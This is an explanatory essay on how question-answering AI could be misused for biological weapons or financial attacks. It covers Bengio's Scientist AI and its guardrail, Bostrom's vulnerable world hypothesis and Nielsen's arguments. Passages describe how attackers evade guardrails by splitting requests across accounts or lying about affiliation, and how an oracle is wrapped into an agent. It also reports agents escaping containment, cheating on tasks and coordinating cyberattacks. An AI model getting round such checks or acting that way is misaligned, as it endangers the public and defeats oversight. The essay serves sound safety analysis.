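# Misuse of AI that answers scientific questions: biological weapons and attacks on the financial system

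## The argument and the terms it uses

People use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer scientific and technical questions, and the best systems can now answer some that no human had answered. Most of these answers are useful or at least harmless, but some could help a person make a biological weapon, meaning a germ or toxin that someone spreads to kill. Others could help a person disrupt the banks, payment networks and markets that an economy depends on. Researchers call it misuse when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.

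The better-known fear about AI is that it will have its own aims and people will be unable to stop it. A common response is to build AI that has no aims, takes no actions, and only answers questions. Misuse is a reason to doubt that this would be enough, because the people asking the questions have aims and can act on the answers.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems can do original research on request. Someone asks a question that has no published answer, and the system works one out.
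2. Some true answers would let a few people do very great harm.
3. Some people want to do very great harm, and some of them will be able to ask.
4. So very great harm can follow from an AI system that has no goals and takes no action.

The conclusion holds even if nothing goes wrong with the AI and its answer is correct, honest and exactly what the user wanted. If anything, accuracy increases the danger, since an attacker with a wrong answer will probably fail.

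The second premise covers two different cases. An AI system might speed up the discovery of a dangerous technology that nobody has yet, or it might widen access to one that only a few experts can now use. Katja Grace and two co-authors distinguish these cases in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a 2024 catalogue of ways AI could endanger humanity through other technologies. They list an obvious objection to the first, that AI should speed up defences too. That objection seems weaker against the second, because an attacker can strike anywhere a vaccine has not reached, so the vaccine has to reach almost everyone.

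The same catalogue includes the argument that large projects have always needed many people, which has held back projects that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop, such as mass murder. If AI does the work, a handful of people can go ahead without recruiting anyone. This is at best half true of an AI system that only answers questions. It can replace the scientists who would have refused to do the thinking, but somebody still has to do the handling, buying and building. Grace and her co-authors add that the argument doesn't show how large the effect is.

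That complaint applies to the whole four-step argument. Its conclusion is only that harm *can* follow, which is also true of a chemistry textbook, but people disagree about how likely the harm is and how much of it would have happened anyway.

The third premise also assumes that attackers can get access to the AI. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says terrorists and rogue states are less likely than major powers to have AI that can create new weapons, because large companies and governments will probably control the strongest systems. It adds that attackers might still gain access by using prompts to get past a system's safety restrictions, stealing a model, or using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Control by major powers is not very reassuring either, because governments have run weapons programmes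 of this kind before.

The worry is common among people who build AI. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how concerned they were about AI letting "dangerous groups make powerful tools", with engineered viruses as the example. 80,000 Hours reports that 73% called it a substantial or extreme concern. The answers don't show whether the researchers thought this was likely or only that it would be terrible if it happened.

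### Tools, agents and other terms

In this debate, a *tool* produces information and leaves a person to act on it. An *agent* pursues a goal by taking actions itself, usually over many steps. A map application that suggests a route to the airport is a tool, while a driverless taxi that takes the passenger there is an agent, even if both run much the same route-finding software. The four premises describe a *research-capable AI tool*, which can work out new scientific or technical answers to people's questions but leaves all action to them.

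The difference between a tool and an agent often lies in how people set a system up. A model that answers questions in a chat window becomes an agent when somebody connects it to a web browser and a bank account and tells it to act on its own. So "this AI is only a tool" describes the system's current setup, which people can change.

*Misuse* is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. *Loss of control* is harm from an AI system pursuing ends that its operators did not intend and cannot stop. A man who sets his dog on a neighbour is misusing the dog, whereas he has lost control if it slips its lead and bites the neighbour while he shouts at it to come back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, putting biological and chemical weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The two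 risks call for different remedies, because an AI system that always obeyed its operators would remove the risk of loss of control but could still be misused.

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the internet and other existing means. If a home baker calls a pastry chef for advice, the uplift is how much better the cake turns out than it would have with a cookbook. Uplift also depends on what the person can already do. Another pastry chef would gain little from the call, and someone who cannot use an oven might gain nothing.

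The comparison with existing means matters because much alarming information is already public. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, wrote in a passage reproduced by AI Impacts that the few available studies found no clear evidence that AI helped people obtain pathogens more than the internet did. By February 2026 the situation had changed. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests, though they did not establish that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, could not rule it out.

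*Dual-use* describes knowledge or tools that serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A device for skimming bank cards is useful only to thieves, so society loses almost nothing by banning it. A key-cutting machine is dual-use because it serves landlords as well as burglars, and banning it would inconvenience many legitimate users. Much of the biology relevant to weapons is similar. 80,000 Hours gives the example of automating laboratory work, which speeds up medical research but could also lower the barrier to making a dangerous virus.

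### From "tool AI" to oracles

The distinction between tools and agents entered the AI safety debate largely as an argument for optimism. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI. The institute expected such an AI to maximise a "utility function", a numerical score for how good an outcome is, and wanted to design a function that was safe to maximise. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky objected that ordinary software does not work this way. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best. A user who dislikes that route can ask for another, and nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick the user into taking the first.

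Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise a quantity P, given data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool reports what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions would also score well on P. In most software the calculation and the execution are separate steps, so a programmer can keep the calculation and leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought that a very powerful AI running as a tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

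This argument answers the fear that a machine will scheme, at least for systems that really do split into two steps. It does not address misuse, because somebody has to choose P. If they choose the number of people a disease kills, the tool reports the best A just as clearly as it would for the number of people a vaccine saves. Karnofsky came to stress this danger too. A 2016 passage by Karnofsky, which AI Impacts quotes, describes AI enabling some enormously powerful technology that then falls into the wrong hands, and calls the potential damage "nearly limitless".

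Meanwhile, academics were discussing *oracles*. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, their oracle might well have goals, and much of the work was about how to confine it. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) briefly acknowledged that owners could use an oracle destructively and that its answers might themselves be dangerous, then turned to whether the oracle could persuade people to release it.

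Armstrong also argued that people could agree more easily on what makes an oracle safe than on what makes an autonomous AI safe. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and neo-Nazis would each want an autonomous AI to have different values, but they would all agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. Armstrong considered this a great simplification, and it is one for the problem of loss of control. It doesn't prevent misuse, because an oracle could meet this shared standard and still give neo-Nazis accurate answers.

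Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide readership. Bostrom compared oracles with *genies*, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and *sovereigns*, which pursue long-range objectives without waiting for commands. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises his point that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended. Bostrom also held that each type can roughly substitute for the others. An oracle cannot build anything, but it can write out the steps for someone who can. Confining an AI to answering questions therefore changes who performs the final act but does not limit what that act might be. Bostrom suggested that an oracle might refuse any question where it predicted that answering would lead to catastrophe, an early version of the refusals in today's commercial systems.

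Bostrom was thinking mainly of the oracle's operator, a person or group who would hold immense power. Quillette (2024) identified ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, as an oracle in Bostrom's sense, and the customised versions released a year later, which users could link to actions, as genies. The operator is now a company whose customers ask the questions, so a trustworthy operator is no longer enough to prevent misuse.

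### What the systems can do now

In 2012 the first premise was speculation. It now describes existing systems, most plainly in mathematics and computer science. One example is matrix multiplication, in which two n-by-n grids of numbers are multiplied together. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and many researchers had guessed that the true minimum was close to n², roughly the time it takes to write down the answer. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page paper proving that the exponent of n in the minimum is exactly 9/4. The result is formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the paper for general readers. Researchers already had a method that fast. The OpenAI paper adds the matching lower bound by proving that, for any n of 2 or more, a method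 built from ordinary arithmetic operations needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting multiplications by fixed numbers.

An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the work in answer to a question. According to *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 research questions and published 730 manuscripts, with each selected result taking about three hours of computation on average. Presumably most of the questions led to nothing that OpenAI thought worth publishing, so research on request is still unreliable, but it is cheap. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), OpenAI put the computing cost of finding solutions to ten open problems at roughly $2,000 in total.

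More than one company has models with this ability, and the public can use some of them. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI each releasing a proof of the same 1970s conjecture about the limits of computation on the same day. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), a paper on connecting points with close to the least total length, contains two theorems whose ideas its authors developed through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra. *Constructive Arboricity in Almost-Linear Time for Dense Graphs* (2026) was developed in the same way with two OpenAI models. This is a clear case of a research-capable AI tool, because people asked the questions, the model answered, and people checked and published the results.

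Mathematics can make these systems look more capable than they would in other sciences, because a computer program can check a proof. When OpenAI released 372 results in October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had understood any of the proofs, yet a program had already checked some of them. No program can verify in the same way that an organism will behave as predicted, so somebody has to do the experiment, which takes time, equipment and skill. The mathematical results establish that AI can find new answers on request, but not how far that ability extends to laboratory work. Financial systems may be closer to mathematics than biology is, because they run largely on software.

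### Three positions

People who accept all four steps still disagree about what follows. Some think AI that answers questions but does not act is safer and worth building deliberately; Bengio's "Scientist AI" proposal is the leading example. They consider loss of control the graver danger, and think society can manage misuse by limiting who may ask and what the system will answer. Others think dangerous answers are enough to cause a catastrophe. They draw on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the conjecture that some discovery could by default bring civilisation down, and they doubt that removing an AI's ability to act makes it much safer if thousands of strangers can act on its answers. A third camp, which includes many sceptics about biological terrorism, thinks a lack of information rarely stops an attacker. In their view, the main obstacles are a lack of materials, money, organisation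 and *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey.

These views can overlap. Someone might favour answer-only AI precisely because they think answers do little for an attacker.

Much of the disagreement is about uplift, meaning how much the answers help someone who wants to do harm. If uplift is small for everyone who would want to do harm, most of the reason to worry about dangerous answers disappears, however capable the AI becomes. If uplift is large, much depends on whether anyone can recognise a dangerous question. An AI service that can tell a weapons project from vaccine research can refuse the first and help with the second, so the case for answer-only AI still holds if the service uses a filter. If the two look alike, or if an attacker can split a project into innocent-looking pieces, the filter will either let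 attackers through or turn away many honest scientists.

The remaining defences are outside the AI: vaccines, disease surveillance, controls on biological materials, and the rules and backup systems that keep a financial shock from spreading. A filter that lets some dangerous answers through is tolerable if these defences can stop an attacker who already has the answer. Otherwise, preventing an attack depends heavily on the filter, and an open-weight model may not have one.

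## The case for AI that answers questions and does not act

Yoshua Bengio's case for AI that only answers questions is mainly about loss of control. It has changed a good deal since 2023, and more of it is now about misuse.

### Two networks and no goals

In his 2023 blog post *AI Scientists*, Bengio began with the problem of alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. An agent told to cure cancer will pick subgoals, and one of them might be to stop anyone from switching it off. Bengio proposed avoiding the problem by building AI that doesn't act in the world. If such an AI can be useful, people can benefit from it without solving alignment first. He modeled it on a theoretical physicist who reads everything and writes papers but never runs an experiment.

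The proposal has two neural networks. The first generates theories. More than one theory fits almost any set of observations, so the network should produce each theory in proportion to P(theory | data), the probability that it is true given the data. That probability depends on how well the theory predicts the data and on how simple it is. In the version that Bengio's group later adopted, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight:

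P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

Suppose some patients on a new drug have fallen ill, and the only two theories are that the drug caused the illness and that the hospital's food did. The drug theory makes the observations twice as likely, but it takes three more bits to state, so its weight relative to the food theory is 2 × 1/8, or 1/4. The drug theory therefore has a probability of 20% and the food theory 80%.

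The second network answers questions by estimating P(answer | question, data). It averages the predictions of the theories, weighted by how probable each theory is. If the drug theory gives the next patient a 90% chance of illness and the food theory gives 5%, the answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22%. A system that used only the most likely theory would answer 5%. Bengio worried that ordinary training produces systems that in effect settle on one explanation out of many like this, and so can be confidently wrong about a danger. Nobody can list every possible theory, so the networks would approximate the calculation, and Bengio expected them to get closer to the exact answer as they grew.

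Neither network has a goal, but Bengio considered the one that writes theories safer. The post calls it the "AI Scientist", and it cannot answer questions. Bengio called the network that answers questions the "AI Agent", although it takes no actions itself, because people can ask it how to achieve a goal and use the answers to direct actions.

The post also said that an AI limited to proposing theories would avoid the problem of bioweapon instructions. That seems too optimistic, since a good theory of how a disease spreads could help a weapons maker who never asked the AI a question. Bengio's later work is more cautious about this.

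### Why understanding might be safer than acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) turned the post into a research plan for a system called Scientist AI. The plan keeps the post's two parts but gives them clearer names. The "world model" generates theories, and the "inference machine" answers questions.

They argue that an AI needs three things to cause the disasters they have in mind: intelligence, the ability to affect the world (which they call "affordances"), and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. Removing any one of these, they claim, would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it has no goals and can only report probabilities.

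Proponents of this approach think it is hard to leave goals out of an AI, because both standard training methods put them in. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for achieving results. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any result, so this training can favour both without anyone intending it. The other method trains a model to imitate human writing. People have goals, and a model that learns to continue their sentences may reproduce those goals.

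Scientist AI would instead learn to explain a fixed set of past data. Given the data and the starting weights, each question has one correct probability, and training pushes the system towards it. A chess program chooses moves because they lead to a win, but a perfectly trained Scientist AI would have no such choice, because any answer other than the correct probability counts as an error. This is the main reason Bengio and colleagues think understanding is safer than acting. They add that more computing power should make Scientist AI safer by bringing it closer to the correct answers, whereas it makes an agent better at exploiting loopholes in a badly specified goal.

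The design also keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next. A theory with a hidden agenda written into it would have to be longer than one without, and each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight. Ten extra bits would divide it by 1,024.

The authors admit that an oracle can still influence the world through the people who read its answers. If voters trusted it so much that they elected whichever candidate it predicted would win, a prediction for either candidate would come true, and the oracle would in effect choose the winner. One remedy they suggest is to ask the oracle what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

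### LawZero's predictor

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build such a system. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics for the system's central part, a "Predictor" that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

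The Predictor's training data distinguish claims from facts. They record most text as a claim that a particular person made at a particular time, and only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs as facts. For example, when the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the Predictor has to find the best explanation for why the society made that claim, which is unlikely to be that the claim is true. Users can then ask the Predictor whether a statement is true, whereas an ordinary language model learns what a person would be likely to write next.

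Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning no part of it may favour a version of the Predictor because of the effects its predictions would have. Developers may not even release two versions and keep the one that turns out to forecast better. Rewarding a forecaster for future accuracy creates an incentive to make the world easier to predict, possibly by making it worse, whereas grading it only on past data does not.

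Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by bad luck, so the authors prove a limit on how likely that is:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The authors think R is tiny because the harms they consider would take many mistakes in exactly the right places. Their example is a mental-health chatbot whose messages the Predictor checks for safety. To do severe harm to 100 users over 100 critical messages each, the Predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make them all would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

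Bengio and colleagues describe the 1% as illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the astronomically small number depends on independence, which seems unlikely here because a Predictor that fails to recognise one manipulative message will probably miss thousands of similar ones. Bengio and colleagues also say that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. The theorem therefore states what would have to be true for the Predictor to be safe, but does not establish whether it is true.

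Nobody has yet trained a full-size version. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described plans to train small models from scratch and to adapt larger existing ones. The mathematical guarantee does not cover the adapted models, though he hopes experiments will show that they become more honest.

### What the design does not prevent

The guarantee concerns harm that the AI would cause of its own accord. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it does not stop bad people from using the AI for something bad, and the 2026 paper excludes misuse from its scope. The theorem would be hard to extend to misuse because it deals with harms that require many coordinated mistakes by the Predictor, whereas a few correct answers might be enough for someone who wants a weapon.

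In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe two ways people could misuse Scientist AI. A user could exploit its answers, for instance to design a bioweapon or tailor propaganda. A user could also turn it into an agent, on purpose or by accident. A short program would query Scientist AI about what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, return the result, and repeat. The program and Scientist AI would together form an agent with the user's goals, even though Scientist AI itself has none. Its lack of memory would not prevent this, because the program can keep a record and include it in every new query.

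### The guardrail

The main technical safeguard against misuse in the Scientist AI proposal is to have the system check its own answers. Before an answer goes out, a guardrail estimates how likely it is to cause serious harm, and withholds it if the probability exceeds a chosen threshold. "Harm" is vague, so the guardrail considers several plausible readings of the safety rule and estimates the chance that the answer breaks at least one. Under the proposal, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, since a weaker one would be easier to fool. Many AI services already use simpler filters, called classifiers, for the same purpose.

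A small example with invented numbers shows how this would work. A stranger asks a question about a virus. The guardrail estimates that 1 in 10,000 people who ask it want to start an outbreak, and that the answer would raise such a person's chance of success by one percentage point. The probability that answering causes an outbreak is then

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

If the threshold is one in 100,000, the stranger gets the answer. If it is one in ten million, the guardrail withholds it.

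The 2026 version of the guardrail measures uplift by comparing the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it does not answer. An answer that an attacker could easily find in a library adds almost no risk, so the guardrail would allow it.

That version uses the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), rather than the simple difference between the two probabilities. For small probabilities, this change depends on the proportional increase. Suppose an answer adds one in a million to the chance of an outbreak. If the chance was one in a million to begin with, the answer doubles it and the log-odds rise by 0.69. If the chance was already 1 in 100, the log-odds rise by only about 0.0001. A fixed threshold could therefore block an answer when the existing risk is low and allow it when the existing risk is high, although the answer adds the same risk in both cases. Designers might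 reduce the problem by defining the harmful event narrowly, as an attack of one specific kind.

### Who asks, and how often

The same answer can carry very different risks depending on who asks for it. If a researcher at a known vaccine laboratory asks, the guardrail might estimate the chance of bad intent at one in a million. The risk then falls to one in 100 million, and the answer passes even the stricter threshold. If the person has just asked how to steal from a laboratory, the chance of bad intent might be one in 100. The risk is then one in 10,000, and the answer fails both thresholds.

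The guardrail thus depends on information about users, who can lie. Bengio and colleagues allow it to use earlier questions as well, which would help against a careless attacker, but a more careful one would claim to work at the vaccine laboratory, and somebody outside the AI would have to check that claim.

Attackers can also look for questions that the guardrail misjudges. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest is "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect and a clever enough opponent will find a way past. For AI agents, Bengio's solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's weaknesses, but nobody can train a human attacker this way. The guardrail could still refuse any question for which its estimate is uncertain. That should make attacks harder, but it is much weaker than the guarantee Bengio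 offers against a rogue Predictor.

Answers that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. An attacker can split a project into innocent-looking questions and spread them over several accounts so that no single history looks suspicious. Small risks also add up across different users. Suppose a service gives ten million answers, each with a risk of just under one in ten million of leading to an outbreak. Every answer passes the stricter threshold, but the expected number of outbreaks is almost one. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one outbreak is about 63%.

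The 2026 paper says that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total risk. It says designers must check or assume that this does not happen, and it mentions dividing a risk budget among the answers as one option. To keep the total risk below one in 1,000 over ten million answers, the average risk per answer has to stay below one in ten billion. If the service used that average as the limit for every answer, it would refuse the vaccine researcher too. Most questions carry far less risk than the researcher's, so a real service could save most of its budget for the few riskier ones. But it would still have to distinguish a risk of one in 100 million from a risk of one in ten billion, and there is no track record for checking such estimates.

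### Who sets the threshold

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should decide how much risk to accept. In practice, whoever runs the system decides, unless a law requires otherwise. The 2026 paper leaves both the risk threshold and the definition of harm to the designers, and calls the definition a very difficult question.

A very low threshold is not always the responsible choice. The guardrail rests on the assumption that silence is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues note that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. A doctor's question about an unfamiliar virus during an outbreak is surely one such case.

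The guardrail does not protect against its own operator. A government that wants a weapon can raise the threshold or remove the guardrail. Bengio acknowledges that someone could remove it, and now thinks that a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control. The 2025 paper says that technical solutions alone cannot deal with misuse and calls for regulation and international treaties. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes placing Scientist AI inside a larger system of independent verification and operational controls. Outsiders could then check whether a company's guardrail works as the company claims, if the company or the law gives them access.

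### Will tools stay tools?

Even if answer-only AI is safer, people may prefer to build AI that acts. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AI systems confined to computation will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than agents that learn by acting. The claim about efficiency is easy to accept, because if a person has to approve and carry out every step, the work goes only as fast as that person. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are already trying to turn their systems into agents because customers want agents.

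The claim about intelligence is more controversial. Gwern holds that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, in which a system improves by acting and seeing what happens. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique posted on an online forum, applies a similar idea to science. Data can show that two things are correlated, but finding out which causes the other generally takes an experiment or an assumption. The critique concludes that a laboratory whose AI cannot explore will always be behind one whose AI can.

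In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio replies by distinguishing between drawing the best conclusions from the available data and deciding which data to collect next. A good predictor can help with both. If two theories predict the same result for one experiment and different results for another, scientists should run the second, and the predictor can calculate how much each experiment is likely to reveal. Humans can then do the laboratory work. The available data also include the results of other people's past experiments. This is a good answer to the claim that answer-only AI cannot do science, but it doesn't rebut the claim that such AI will be slower.

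People have recently obtained major results in mathematics by asking models questions, which supports Bengio up to a point. But AI companies train their leading models partly by reinforcement learning, so these results are evidence that answer-only *use* can be productive and provide little evidence about Bengio's way of training.

A tool's advice can also lead users to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, describes a hypothetical user who asks a tool for the best plan that their resources allow. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could recommend this simply because it is correct, without any desire for freedom. A cautious user can decline, and a guardrail can estimate how dangerous the plan is, but an attacker would probably follow the advice.

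Bengio's own programme has moved towards agents as well. His September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents, so he plans to use the Predictor first as a guardrail on other companies' agents, and later as the core of a safer agent. That agent would use the Predictor to identify the action most likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The interviewer mentioned an old criticism, that people could too easily convert an oracle into an agent. Bengio now intends to make that conversion himself, and argues that the safety guarantees can survive it.

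Gwern seems right about what people will build, but the argument doesn't show that a predictor is as dangerous as an agent. An agent built around an honest predictor may well be safer than an agent without one.

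## The case that dangerous answers are enough

A predictor that never lies and never acts would still give true answers to its users, some of whom would be dangerous. Bengio's 2023 post pictured AI doing the science while people decided what to do with it, and an early critic replied that some people, scientists included, have very bad ethics. The critic proposed turning ethics into a science and handing that to AI too, at which point AI might as well act for itself. This proposal brings back the risk of losing control of AI, which Bengio was trying to avoid, but the objection holds without it, and other writers have taken the objection much further.

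### Power, whoever uses it

Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) gives perhaps the fullest version of this argument. Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, asks what would happen if people built artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Most of the debate is about whether such a system would escape human control. Nielsen takes that possibility seriously but thinks the more basic issue is how much power the system confers, whether a person or a machine uses it. He thinks people who find a rogue machine implausible often make the mistake of dismissing the whole danger for that reason.

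Nielsen's argument starts from the claim that deep understanding of the world is dual-use. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the bombs. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, adds that people who learn to control a system well enough to improve it can often use that control to make it worse. He admits that this is a rule of thumb, and that only experience can show whether deeper understanding does more good than harm.

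He next considers possible "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that are cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. If such recipes exist, AI that speeds up science would find them sooner and reduce the expertise and money a person needs to follow one.

Nielsen illustrates this with a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI to design a virus that would cause a devastating pandemic, and to help make and release it. He agrees that developers have had some success in making their models refuse such requests, but he expects other people to build models that don't. Armed forces and many open-source developers are unlikely to accept AI that withholds truths from them. He also thinks unrestricted models are easier to build. "Understand the world" is a clear target, whereas a restricted model also needs rules about which truths are too dangerous,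 and people disagree about those rules. In an earlier piece, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen wrote that safety measures would have to work on every such system that anyone ever builds. Open-weight models make this harder because users can alter them.

This argument is convincing about the long run. In the short run, only a few organisations can afford to build the most capable models, so an unrestricted equivalent might arrive some time after the restricted original. Nielsen replies that costs fall quickly. Building GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, once took a large team and a lot of money, but by 2023 small groups could build better models on modest budgets. A careful developer can still give others time to prepare, though the benefit depends on how they use it.

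Some of the power of the superintelligence in the 2025 essay comes from its ability to act in the physical world, which an AI that only answers questions lacks. The 2023 notes are closer to the case of an AI tool that can do research. In them, Nielsen argues that superintelligence would greatly amplify the power of individuals and groups even if people used it purely as a tool, because it would speed up their understanding.

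Nielsen argues that safety research that makes AI obey its users also makes the AI easier to sell, which attracts investment and brings dangerous capabilities closer. By this reasoning, even a successful Scientist AI could make the world less safe. That seems too strong. Even if lack of control isn't the root of the problem, developers need reliable control over a model to make it withhold dangerous answers.

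### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nielsen's recipes for ruin are an extreme case of an idea in Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented once it has been drawn.

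His main example is an alternative history. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his version, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, and the physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in the 1930s. Szilard would want other physicists to stop publishing, but he could hardly persuade them without explaining why, and each explanation would spread the secret. A government might ban physics or confiscate glass, but somebody would eventually work out the method, and many cities would be destroyed.

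The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
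- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems that require countries to cooperate.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. The first would now mean about 1.2 billion deaths. The second would be far worse than the Great Depression, when world output fell by 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years, by Bostrom's figures. A financial attack could therefore do enormous damage and still fall well short of his threshold.

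Bostrom describes several kinds of vulnerability. The most relevant here is that mass destruction could become too easy for small groups. What counts as too easy depends on how much damage each attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Biology dominates the discussion because a germ, unlike a bomb, can spread after it is released.

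Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true. He says only that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

### What AI would add

The hypothesis does not require AI. Nielsen accepts this, and describes AI as a supercharger for dangers that people might otherwise have found only after centuries, or never.

The catalogue from AI Impacts points to speed, wider access and less need for willing helpers. Speed matters partly because a danger that arrives sooner leaves less time to prepare. Wider access is most worrying when a technology helps small groups attack without helping everyone else defend themselves. Needing fewer helpers, such as scientists, also makes a plot easier to hide, because fewer people know about it and might call the police.

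AI Impacts also lists an objection to all of these arguments, which is that many technologies speed up other technologies and it isn't clear that AI is worse than the rest. Libraries and the internet have helped poisoners too. Only measurements of uplift can settle whether AI is worse.

### Many attackers with small chances

Even if each attacker will almost certainly fail, the chance that one of them succeeds can be substantial. If n people try independently, and each has a probability p of succeeding in a given year, the probability of at least one success is

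1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The following figures are purely illustrative and assume 200 attackers.

| Each attacker's yearly chance of success | At least one success in a year | At least one success in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2% | about 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 18% | about 86% |

When the chances are small, multiplying each attacker's chance of success by ten has about the same effect as multiplying the number of attackers by ten. AI that made existing plotters more competent could therefore be as dangerous as AI that inspired many new ones. Bostrom makes the general point in a note that the probability of somebody taking an action approaches one as the number of people who might each take it independently grows.

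The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and they may not be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the kind of attack all the attackers have in mind cannot work, and a 10% chance that it can, in which case each attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of success. Each attacker's average chance is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one success in a year is about 9%, half the figure in the table, because in most cases all 200 fail together. Nobody knows the real values of n or p, or what share of their difficulties the attackers have in common.

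### Few people want mass harm

One objection is that there may be very few attackers. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a related objection, that developing a catastrophic technology doesn't make anyone likely to use it. The history of nuclear weapons supports this, since nine states have them and none has used one in war since 1945.

States can be deterred, however, because they have cities to lose. Bostrom is thinking of people who can't be deterred, and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion. He offers little evidence for this figure beyond the variety of human motives, which include hatred, revenge, delusion and curiosity. The table assumes far fewer, about one person in 40 million. Nielsen points to a long history of groups that tried to bring about the apocalypse, including the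 Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, though he says such people have often been incompetent.

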